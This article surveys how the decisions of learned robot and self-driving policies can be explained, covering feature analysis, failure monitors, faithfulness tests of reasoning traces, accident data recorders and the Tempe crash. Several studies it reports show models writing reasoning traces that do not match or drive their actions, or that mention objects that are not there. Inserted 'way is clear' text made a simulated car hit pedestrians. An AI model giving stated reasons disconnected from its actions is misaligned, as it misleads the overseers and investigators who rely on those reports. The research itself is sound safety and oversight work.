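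Another of their findings matters for anyone hoping to read reasons out of activations. A simple classifier could tell from a model's late layers what type of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs. The network contained the information, but the movement didn't depend on it. (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, an October 2026 study, uses similar interventions to trace how altered instructions affect π0.5 and a newer GR00T model.)

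Ahmed and colleagues come closest to a usable explanation. Their system, MIND, untangles the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *α*ᵢ*u*ᵢ.

The directions *u*ᵢ are the features, *α*ᵢ is how strongly each one is active, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *α*ᵢ.

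The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Because there are four times as many features as numbers in the layer, a condition such as "gripper near the bowl" can have its own direction.

MIND then names a feature from a fixed list of concepts. It keeps the name only if, in runs not used to choose it, the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active. This is stricter than the earlier practice of having a person look at examples and write down what they had in common. Swann and colleagues used that method earlier in 2026 and, as Ahmed and colleagues report, found that most features had memorised particular scenes and at most one in ten was general.

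The disagreement may arise because Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of each camera frame before looking for features, whereas MIND treats each position in the frame separately. Grant and colleagues found that averaging can ruin a policy's performance. When they passed π0.5's activations through an autoencoder trained on averages, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder reproduced over 95% of the variation in its input.

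Ahmed and colleagues also forced named features on in simulation. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion features, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Forcing on the feature named for one direction cut movement in that direction from 36% of steps to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues trace the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions. Even so, a name that correctly predicts when a feature is active can give the wrong idea of what the feature does.

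MIND works well as a failure alarm in simulation. For π0.5, it scored a failed run higher than a successful one 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a monitor that used all the raw activations, and it raised half as many false alarms. On a real arm, its main version was indistinguishable from chance, partly because operators stopped failing runs after about two seconds. A variant that the researchers had specified beforehand caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm.

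MIND is much worse at identifying what went wrong. A language model turns the active features into a short note, for example that the policy began closing the gripper before it represented the bowl as within reach. That would be a real explanation, since an onlooker could not tell this failure from a misjudged position. But the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and 3 of 8 on the real arm. Most statements in the notes matched the record of features, so Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to the short list of concepts. A hospital could use such a system to stop a robot, but shouldn't yet give its notes to a nurse as the explanation.

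### Should the policy be readable from the start?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She pointed out that a separate explanation can't always agree with the original model, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell when. Rudin also disputed that opaque models are generally more accurate, especially where the data consist of meaningful quantities such as a person's age or number of previous offences.

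VIPER meets her standard if the decision tree replaces the network. MIND and saliency maps don't meet it, and the 33 wrong notes out of 48 are the kind of error she meant.

The usual reply is that a robot arm working from camera images has no meaningful quantities to start with. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, and a rule such as "if pixel 40,112 is brighter than 0.3, turn left" is readable but doesn't explain the robot's decision. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* notes that recent interpretable methods for video games avoid this problem by first using a neural network to pick out the objects. This makes the policy readable, but the network that picks out the objects is still not.

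The reply probably still holds for manipulation. Grant and colleagues measured success rates of 86% to 93% for π0.5 on LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and 91% to 99% for a later version of OpenVLA. Nobody seems to have shown a policy that is readable all the way from camera image to motor command and comes close to these rates. But these scores overstate how capable the learned policies are, since such models did badly when Zhou and colleagues moved the objects. A readable program that measured the object's position might handle that change better, and a direct comparison would be more useful than either side's general argument.

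For the delivery robot, the reply applies only to the bed detector. A conventional route planner already seemed the better choice because of the investigators' log, and using one would also follow Rudin's advice. The hospital could then accept an opaque detector, as long as someone tests it thoroughly.

### The bed in corridor A

The three methods can help determine what the software responded to, provided that the hospital has kept the image and the exact version of the network. Studying the software alone cannot establish whether a bed really stood in corridor A, though a porter or footage from a second camera might settle that.

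To use a saliency map, an engineer would start with the saved image and the score of 0.62. If the map highlights the shadow of a linen cart, that suggests a false report, which she can test by setting up the corridor again without the cart. If the score drops to 0.1, the cart or its shadow was responsible. If it stays near 0.62, the map was misleading. A map that highlights a real bed needs the same test, because the detector may have been responding to the porter beside it.

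A decision tree takes a detector report such as "bed, 0.62" as input and can't check it, so it would give the same answer whether the report was true or false. It can establish how the robot uses the report. A solver could cover every confidence from 0 to 1 and prove, for example, that the robot never enters a corridor when the detector reports an obstacle with confidence above 0.5. The same proof would show that every false report above 0.5 causes a detour.

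If a learned policy replaced both the detector and the planner, engineers would have to look for a feature that is active when a bed blocks the way. If this feature was active and the corridor was empty, the policy had probably registered a bed that wasn't there. If it was inactive and the robot turned, something else probably caused the turn. Even if the feature met MIND's standard, up to one in ten of its activations could occur without a bed, so engineers could conclude little from a single activation.

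The engineers could also switch the feature off in a simulation of the same trip. If the robot then drove into corridor A, they would have good evidence that the feature had caused the turn. If it still avoided corridor A, the result would be harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations they tried, apparently because the models store the same concept in several features. All three groups worked with robot arms, so researchers would first have to find out whether a policy that drives through buildings has a feature for a blocked corridor.

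## Whether a robot's stated reasoning matches its actions

Reading a reason out of a network's activations takes an engineer and a good simulator. Some newer robot models write a sentence or two before they move, called a reasoning trace, which seems to make that work unnecessary. If the hospital robot ran on such a model, it might output "bed ahead, taking corridor B" and then turn. A nurse would naturally take this text for an explanation, but it may have had nothing to do with the turn. Most tests of whether reasoning traces are connected to actions in robots and cars date from 2026.

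### How a model learns to write before it moves

*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual method for training robots to state their reasoning. Developers start with recordings of robots doing tasks, which contain images and movements but no reasons, and use other AI models to add the reasons. For an arm picking up corn, the added text might give a plan (move to the corn, grasp it, lift it), the current step, the direction of the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and the corn in the image. Developers put this text before the recorded movement and train the robot's model to predict both in that order. In operation, the model generates the text, then the movement.

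The added text is another model's guess at reasons that would fit the movement. A policy trained on it learns to produce sentences and movements that suit the scene, but the training doesn't force the movements to depend on the sentences. Fluent text is also easy to produce. Zawalski and colleagues' model could write traces for types of robot it had never seen in annotated examples.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 divides reasoning between two models. One breaks a request into steps, such as packing a rain jacket, and the other breaks each step into movements that last a few seconds. The 2025 report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* shows the written reasoning, or traces, from a humanoid packing a bag. When a water bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left, the model switched to the left hand in its next trace. Google DeepMind says that people can use the traces to inspect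 planned actions and predict the robot's next steps, and that this improves trust and safety. It calls the evidence for this qualitative, but its measurements showed that robots made more progress on multi-step tasks when the model wrote traces.

NVIDIA tried to improve the annotations for its driving model, Alpamayo-R1. Its report, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), criticises earlier datasets for vague advice, irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and citing events from later in the video, which the driver couldn't have known about. NVIDIA's annotators pick at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list, and cite only causes visible beforehand. The model writes a short trace of this kind. A separate decoder then uses the trace, the camera images and the car's recent motion to compute about six seconds of driving.

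NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to reward agreement between the model's written reasoning and its path. It reports that this improved the consistency of reasoning and action by 37%, and the quality of the reasoning, as scored by another AI model, by 45%. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that outside researchers have tested lacks this training, so their results can't confirm or refute the 37% figure. Alpamayo 1.5, the 2026 successor to Alpamayo-R1, includes the training.

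Other recent models are moving away from plain text. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) describes a robot-arm model that can go back to the image while reasoning. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several models that reason in "latent" form, as numbers inside the network. A nurse can't read this latent reasoning unless developers add a way to translate the numbers.

### What a faithful trace would have to do

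Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot actually chose its action. They write a reasoning policy as

π(*a*, *z* | *o*) = π(*z* | *o*) π(*a* | *z*, *o*),

where *o* is what the robot observes, *z* is the trace and *a* is the action. The model writes the trace from what it observes, and then chooses the action from the trace and the observation together. The second *o* causes the difficulty, because it lets the robot steer by the image and ignore its own text. Under the strictest definition in the paper, the action would depend on nothing but the last step of the trace. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would then have to produce a right turn.

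The hospital robot's trace is faithful only if its words influence the turn and the bed they mention led to the turn. Either condition can hold without the other. The model might invent a bed, write it down and turn because of what it wrote, even though the corridor is empty. Or a real bed might produce the sentence and the turn independently, so that the sentence is true but has no effect on the turn.

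Researchers developed most of the tests on language models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which cues that never appeared in a model's reasoning shifted its answers by up to 36%. The title of a 2026 paper, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, suggests that rewarding models for correct answers has not solved the problem. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) cites recent warnings that no single measure settles whether reasoning is faithful.

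### Changing the words

Manalu and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, edited the traces of four driving models and had each model compute a new path from the same images. One edit reversed the decision, for example from passing a stopped truck on the left to passing it on the right. Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so they also paraphrased each trace and calculated

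Δ = *d*(edited) − *d*(paraphrased),

where *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

In Alpamayo 1.5, reversing the decision in the text moved the path 0.64 m more than paraphrasing did. This was about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, so the text had some influence, but much less than the images. In another model, ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing. Deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler affected ORION and a third model, AutoVLA, far more (15.7% of the camera effect on average) than changing its meaning did (3.3%).

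Nguyen and colleagues, at Uber, found that the text of ORION's reasoning affected its driving regardless of what the text meant. They took a reasoning trace from a moment when the model had braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty simulated road. The predicted path became shorter in 81.9% of steps. With the same words in random order, it became shorter in 81.4% of steps. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path in 90.4% of steps, and by nearly twice as much.

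In the same simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. When the researchers inserted text about a nonexistent car ahead, it drove 20.1 m less in 5.9 seconds. They also placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the way was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, although it always stopped without the text. When a stopped car filled the lane, the text had no effect. Nguyen and colleagues consider these effect sizes upper bounds because the simulator's images differ from the real footage in NVIDIA's training data, which probably weakened the model's vision.

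A reasoning trace that steers the robot explains its actions better than one that doesn't, but an error in the trace can also make the robot act wrongly. If the hospital bought such a robot, it should insist on a safety function that uses only sensor readings, not the trace, to stop the robot for people.

Correcting a trace can also make driving safer. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a second model that monitors Alpamayo 1.5 as it writes a trace, predicts whether the finished trace will be wrong, and if so steers the choice of words. The share of traces that an AI judge rated correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The driving model was unchanged, so the change in the text presumably caused the drop. But over all 888 drives, collisions fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not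 significant. Subtracting the difficult drives shows that collisions rose slightly in the 588 easier ones.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports the opposite for the same model. Traces that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration produced nearly identical paths, and the text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 in any configuration. The modest influence that Manalu and colleagues measured would be easy to miss while the cameras are working, but that doesn't explain why none appeared when the model had less visual information. The three studies that found an influence are probably more reliable, because a flaw in how researchers insert text could easily hide an effect but would be less likely to make a car brake for "brake" and speed up for "accelerate".

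### Removing the words

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, studied why traces help robots. They trained a robot-arm model on traces but left the trace out of some examples, so that the model could run with or without writing one. Without traces, it completed 89.4% of the tasks in LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and ran about three times as fast as a model trained to write a trace every time, which completed 90.8%. On these tasks, most of the benefit evidently came from learning to write traces, and little from writing them while running.

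The result did not fully carry over to a real robot arm with more varied tasks, where the model that wrote full traces did best and the one that wrote none sometimes picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues suspect that the simulated tasks vary so little that a model can memorise the reasoning. They also gave a model empty tokens in place of text, to test whether traces help only by giving it more time to compute. Performance fell by 3.8% on average, so the content of the traces seems to matter, at least during training.

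Karnik and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model whose developers used reinforcement learning partly to tie its actions to its reasoning. They removed or replaced the model's reasoning traces and had it attempt the same 100 simulated episodes under each condition.

| Text given to the model | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% |
| A correct trace | 89% |
| Its own trace with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
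| Gibberish | 90% |
| No trace | 91% |

None of these differences is significant, though a true effect of up to about 10 percentage points could go undetected in so few episodes. Even gibberish text changed the gripper's commands in 22.2% of the short runs of movement that followed an edit, but the changes had no clear relation to what the text said. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the developers' own report, credits explicit reasoning with helping the model keep track of long tasks. Training on traces may well have helped in this way, even if the model now makes little use of them.

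*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested the same model on ten tasks in which the scene alone does not reveal the goal. According to Karnik and colleagues, changing the object named in the trace affected the model's success on those tasks, but changing the order of the steps or the spatial terms did not. In their own episodes, changing the object made no detectable difference. The trace may affect the model's actions mainly when the image leaves the choice open. This would resemble the results for Alpamayo 1.5, where inserted text overrode the model's response to a pedestrian but not to a car filling the lane.

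If a robot performs just as well without its reasoning trace, it doesn't need the trace, but the trace may still affect what it does when present. In a larger set of 1,509 episodes, correcting DeepThinkVLA's reasoning left its success rate at about 78% but turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. If removing the trace lowers performance, the text was useful in some way, perhaps as a place to note where objects were, which helps the robot but isn't a reason for choosing one action over another.

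### Comparing the words with the movement

Manalu and colleagues took cases where a model's reasoning trace described a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance. A hospital could run this test from its own logs, without access to the model.

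Those last two figures are a crude measure of whether the car's reasoning matches its actions. NVIDIA's list of decisions includes small "nudges" around an obstacle, after which the car returns to its original position in the lane, so the side on which its path ends several seconds later may be a poor indicator of whether it nudged. Alpamayo 1.5's trace may also affect its speed more than its steering, since the clearest effects in Nguyen and colleagues' tests involved braking.

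High agreement can be just as misleading. ORION's speed agreed with its text in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance, even though the meaning of the text did not affect its speed. The model apparently responded to the scene separately in text and in movement. Alpamayo 1.5 agreed with its text only 13% of the time at 10–20 m from a stopped car, because it had braked early and was already moving very slowly while its text still called for slowing down. Someone who judged the two models by agreement alone would wrongly trust ORION's explanations over Alpamayo's.

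DeepThinkVLA did badly on this test too. About 81% of its traces included a plan to grasp or release something. In the movement that followed, the gripper moved as planned 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and otherwise stayed within 2 mm of where it was. Many of the cases where the gripper stayed still may not contradict the trace, since an arm that is still reaching for a bowl doesn't need to close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the trace included a plan to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

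Developers can train models so that their stated reasoning better matches their actions. Foutter and colleagues first examined 200 driving samples from the Alpamayo models and found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then built an AI critic that checks whether the scene description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. Rewarding a model for passing these checks raised their measure of faithfulness by 4% over a model trained only to match text and action. They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using its stated reasoning.

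In *Do What You Say* (2025), the robot generates several possible sequences of actions, and a program selects one that carries out the written plan. The plan is therefore a cause of the movement, because a different plan would lead to a different selection. However, this selection does not make the plan's description of the corridor any more accurate.

### "Bed ahead, taking corridor B"

Suppose the nurse sees this trace on a screen. If the manufacturer has measured how often the robot takes the route given in its traces, she can treat "taking corridor B" as a forecast of known reliability and expect her delivery a little later. She can't safely conclude that there is a bed in corridor A. In Nguyen and colleagues' scenarios with a pedestrian in the lane, ORION's traces included things that weren't there in 50–72% of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 17–19%. She also can't conclude that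 a bed, if there is one, was the reason for the turn. An explanation built from a planner's records would be a better guide to the reason.

An investigator who finds the trace in a log can conclude that the model output those words at that time. If the trace never mentions the visitor in corridor B, the cameras did not necessarily miss that person. Alpamayo 1.5's output mentioned a pedestrian in the vehicle's lane only about 76% of the time until the vehicle was within 10 m.

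With the saved images and the exact version of the model, the investigator can run two experiments. She can replace the trace with "corridor clear, taking corridor A" and see where the robot goes. She can also erase the bed from the images and let the model write a new trace. When Manalu and colleagues erased objects from road scenes, the new traces stopped mentioning those objects, but the new paths did not always follow the new traces.

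| With the new trace | With the bed erased | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A | Takes A | The bed led to the turn, probably by way of the words |
| Takes B | Takes A | The bed led to the turn, but the words mattered little |
| Takes A | Takes B | The words can steer the robot, but it would have turned without the bed |
| Takes B | Takes B | Neither the words nor the bed was necessary for the turn |

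In the last two cases, the bed might still have been enough by itself to send the robot to corridor B, if a locked fire door would also have sent it there. She should repeat each experiment many times, with paraphrased traces for comparison, because these models generate text partly at random. When Karnik and colleagues sampled six traces from a single scene, some contradicted each other. If the hospital kept the text but not the images or the model, she can't run either experiment, and "bed ahead" remains an unverified statement about both the corridor and the robot.

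## Recording decisions for accident investigators

An investigator can rerun the robot's choice with the bed erased only if a data recorder saved the images before the robot moved on. A data recorder is a device or program that keeps a time-stamped record of what a robot sensed, decided and did. Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and in *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry recorders too. They called theirs an ethical black box because they thought it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one.

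UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* says such a device would log the robot's internal state, its key decisions and a sample of its sensor data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that it also store each step of the robot's ethical reasoning so that an investigator could find out exactly why a decision was wrong, but this assumes that the robot reasons in explicit steps.

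### The 2022 draft standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots designed to interact with people. The recorder holds three types of record.

| Record | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | The robot's name and maker, a responsible person's contact details and the recorder's version. The robot's version and serial number are optional. |
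| Data data | One | How many robot data records there are, when the recorder wrote the oldest and newest, and where the next one goes |
| Robot data | As many as fit | The robot's clock time. Wheel movements, sensor readings, images, sound, spoken or typed commands, and decisions with their reasons are optional. |

The recorder writes the robot data in order and overwrites the oldest record when its memory is full. The draft suggests saving wheel and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, a camera image every 10 seconds, and a user's commands whenever they occur. That makes 36 records a minute, not counting commands. At that rate, a recorder with room for 400 records, as in one of the draft's examples, would hold the last 11 minutes.

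Two seconds between readings is a long time for a robot in a corridor, because at 1 m/s it travels 2 m in that time. If its contact with the visitor lasted half a second, there is a 75% chance that the robot recorded no reading during the contact.

The draft also has no trigger to protect records from being overwritten. Crash recorders in cars have one, usually a sudden change of speed. A delivery robot would need others, such as pressure on its bumper, an emergency stop or a button for staff. The button matters most when the sensors have missed a person, because the robot then won't save the record automatically.

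Each record includes the time on the recorder's clock and the time on the robot's clock, so an investigator can see the difference between them. Clocks outside the robot are harder to match. If the hospital's corridor camera runs 1.5 seconds ahead of the recorder, an investigator who trusts both clocks will misplace a robot moving at 1 m/s by 1.5 m. She can correct this error using an event that both devices recorded, such as a door opening.

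To detect damage, the recorder adds a checksum to each record, a short code computed from the record's contents. If a fault corrupts the record, the code no longer matches. But the draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, which gives little protection against tampering, since anyone who alters a record can compute a new code for it. (The draft also asks for a 64-bit code and allows it eight hexadecimal characters, which hold only 32 bits.) A stronger design links the records in a chain:

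*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁).

Here *r*ₙ is the *n*th record, and *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data into a code such that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same code. Each code depends on the one before, so changing record 200 changes every code from that point on. A forger could still recompute all those codes. To guard against this, the recorder can send its latest code every minute to a computer the forger doesn't control.

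Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft also lists answering "why did you just do that?" as a use for the recorder, but acknowledges in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule. The hospital robot could avoid the conflict by keeping a second copy of its recent decisions for the nurse's "why" button.

The bigger weakness is that a robot data record requires little beyond its times and checksum, so a recorder that saved no decisions could still conform. Winfield (2022) calls the draft incomplete in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* and says it covers only the data and their format.

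### Six lines from corridor B

Suppose the delivery robot has such a recorder, and its maker has chosen to save decisions with their reasons. These are six of its entries for the trip, reworded for readability.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Camera | Image saved |
| 14:02:10.2 | Detector | Bed in corridor A, confidence 0.62 |
| 14:02:10.3 | Decision | Take corridor B, because 0.62 is above the limit of 0.50 |
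| 14:02:40.0 | Wheels and laser | Commanded speed 1.0 m/s, actual speed 1.0 m/s, nearest obstacle 0.8 m |
| 14:02:42.0 | Wheels and laser | Commanded speed 1.0 m/s, actual speed 0.9 m/s, nearest obstacle 0.8 m |
| 14:03:16.0 | Decision | Stop, because the robot has reached the ward |

The log is enough to answer the nurse's question. The robot took the longer corridor because of a detection, and the stated reason shows that it applied the threshold rule without comparing distances. The log also shows that corridor B is 25 m longer, which adds 25 seconds at this speed, so the detour would not explain a ten-minute delay in the medication.

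Investigators can check the saved image to see whether there really was a bed, if the lighting was good and the camera pointed the right way.

The visitor's question remains mostly unanswered. The robot slowed slightly between 14:02:40 and 14:02:42, when it may have touched her or crossed a door strip. The obstacle 0.8 m away could have been the visitor or the wall. The log doesn't show how much clearance the robot was meant to keep, or whether the laser could detect someone at her height and angle. An investigator would have to ask her where she stood, measure the corridor and drive the robot past a dummy.

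None of the six lines identifies the software that made the decision. In the draft, the robot's version is an optional entry in the single meta data record. If the maker updates the robot, that record can't show which version made each stored decision. Adding the version to every decision would take only a few characters.

### Replaying a learned decision

With a learned policy, the third line would probably lose its second half. What the recorder can do is save enough for someone to run the decision again. Write the policy as

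*a* = π(*o*, *m*; θ, *s*),

where *a* is the movement, *o* is everything the robot sensed, *m* is the instruction and whatever the policy retained from earlier moments, θ is the set of weights and *s* is the random seed. Some policies begin with random numbers and refine them into a movement, and others choose words partly at random. The seed is the number that starts the random sequence, so the same seed gives the same sequence again.

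The recorder must save all of these except the weights, which are too large to copy each time. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. The robot can log a hash of the weights instead, and the manufacturer can keep one full copy of every version it releases. If the robot queries a language model on a remote server, the recorder must also save the reply, because the company that runs the server may replace the model before the investigation.

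The recorded inputs have to be exact. The draft stores images as JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space. A detector that output 0.62 for the original image might output 0.58 for the JPEG, and with a limit of 0.60 the robot would take the other corridor. The draft also stores only one image every ten seconds, so for a policy that acts ten times a second, 99 of every 100 images would be missing.

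Saving the output lets investigators check the rest of the record. If the replay produces the recorded movement, they have probably reconstructed the decision and can start to alter the inputs. If it doesn't, something is missing or different. Even the type of processor can matter, because processors may round numbers slightly differently, which can change a close decision.

Once a replay reproduces the robot's decision, the investigator can start looking for the reason by erasing the bed from the image or switching off an internal feature, and seeing whether the decision changes. Each replay covers only one decision. If the change sends the robot into corridor A, where the real robot never went, the recording has no images of what it would see next, so the investigator needs a simulator from then on.

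### What cars have to record

Road vehicles have binding rules on recorders, but some require only a narrow log. Under UN Regulation 160, crash recorders in cars save the car's speed and the driver's use of the pedals for the 5 seconds before a crash, and the change of speed during it. Recording starts when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or when an airbag fires. A delivery robot travelling at 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) is too slow to trigger such a recorder, even by driving into a wall.

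UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car on a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. The required data storage system logs when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or registers a collision. Each entry has a timestamp accurate to a second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The log therefore shows whether the person or the system was driving. It may also show why control changed hands, for example because the driver turned the wheel, but not why the system steered or braked as it did.

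A third regulation goes further. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June. Vehicles must store safety-relevant data for oversight, and manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road. The new regulation is UN Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, but not hospital robots.

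UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which seems too early for Regulation 185. Countries normally have six months to object to a new UN Regulation. The same forum adopted Regulation 157 in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. On that timetable, Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027.

The new storage system may include images. In April 2026 the drafters proposed making them compulsory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Later edits changed the recording specifications, so manufacturers will need the adopted text for the details. Images would help investigators a good deal by showing what was in front of the car, but they would not show what the software identified it as.

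The rules for crash recorders are also changing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and industry still disagreed at a June 2026 meeting over how often the recorders should take readings. That spring, the group working on recorders had not settled whether their memory must survive a fire. It also postponed deciding what crash recorders in automated vehicles should do, because their data may overlap with data from the new storage system. Further stages of the crash-recorder rules are due in March 2027 and November 2028.

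### The crash in Tempe

A developer's own log can contain much more, as a crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report in 2019.

The car's log showed that its radar had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so she was about 110 m away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and switched between the two several times. At 2.6 seconds before impact it classified her as a bicycle, then as "other", then as a bicycle again. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

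Each time the software relabelled her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as stationary, or as moving along a lane, while she walked across the road. It detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but waited one second before responding, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

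A crash recorder would have shown a car that hardly slowed. A log of who was driving would have shown that the automation was on until the operator took the wheel just before the impact. Neither would have recorded the changing labels, the lost positions or the one-second delay, which were the faults engineers could fix. A recorder that followed the 2022 draft standard might have missed them too, because at one reading every 2 seconds it would have captured two or three labels in 5.6 seconds. A recorder should save a classification whenever it changes, which takes very little memory.

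The board's main finding, however, depended on evidence from outside the log. Video from inside the car and data from a streaming service showed that the operator had been looking at a phone. The board gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Someone who read only the software's log would probably have blamed the classifier and overlooked Uber's reliance on a bored operator to catch the software's mistakes.

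### Staged robot accidents

There have been few such investigations of robots in buildings, so researchers from Bristol and Oxford staged their own in a project called RoboTIPS. They had volunteers act out an accident with a real robot, then brought in investigators who did not know the script.

In the staged pilot of April 2022, a neighbour found an elderly man on his kitchen floor while his care robot, a Pepper, wandered about. The robot should have called for help but apparently hadn't. The investigators examined the robot's log and questioned the man, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the house manager. These accounts were not always reliable, but the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that new investigators also did so when the team staged the full version that July.

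The second case, in June 2023, involved psychological harm. A girl had grown so attached to a toy robot dog that it caused her stress, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical reasons, the team acted out only the investigation. The investigators used witness accounts and the log to find the cause of the dog's misbehaviour.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the three. In February 2024 a volunteer called "Paul" wore powered arm supports to lift boxes in a mock warehouse. He scuffled with his supervisor, "Mike", who fell. Paul then went back to work alone, and a box fell on his face. The recorder was supposed to save 12 values once a second, including muscle signals from his upper arms and the position of each elbow. Because of a fault on the day, it saved no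 muscle signals.

The investigators concluded with high confidence that the arm supports had lost power while Paul was lifting. Every value in the log had dropped to zero at that moment, and the organisers had indeed cut the power. The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour, but without the muscle signals they had little confidence in that evidence.

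The zeros could come from a power loss or from a fault in the recorder. Winfield and colleagues call them clear and unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but later in the same paper they acknowledge the second possibility and recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The robot in corridor B needs a heartbeat too, because without one an investigator can't tell a minute with nothing to record from a minute when the recorder failed.

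The investigators also found the muscle and control data hard to interpret, and wanted a tool that would plot the values or play them back. They thought reading the log before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. The Tempe log could have misled people for the same reason.

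These exercises are useful rehearsals but weak evidence that recorders improve investigations. The people who designed the recorder also wrote the accident scripts, and no second team investigated the same accident without the log. The leader of the exoskeleton investigation had co-written *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) with Winfield and Jirotka. None of the robots is described as running on a large learned policy, so the exercises also can't show how investigators would handle a robot that does.

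### Privacy, storage and security

Storage is the easiest requirement to calculate. An uncompressed image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up about 0.9 MB. Recording ten images a second, which is enough to replay a policy that acts at that rate, takes about 800 GB a day for each camera. The draft's schedule of one image every 10 seconds takes 2.7 GB a day if each image is 307,200 bytes, as in its example. Written decisions of 100 bytes each, recorded once a second, take up less than 9 MB a day.

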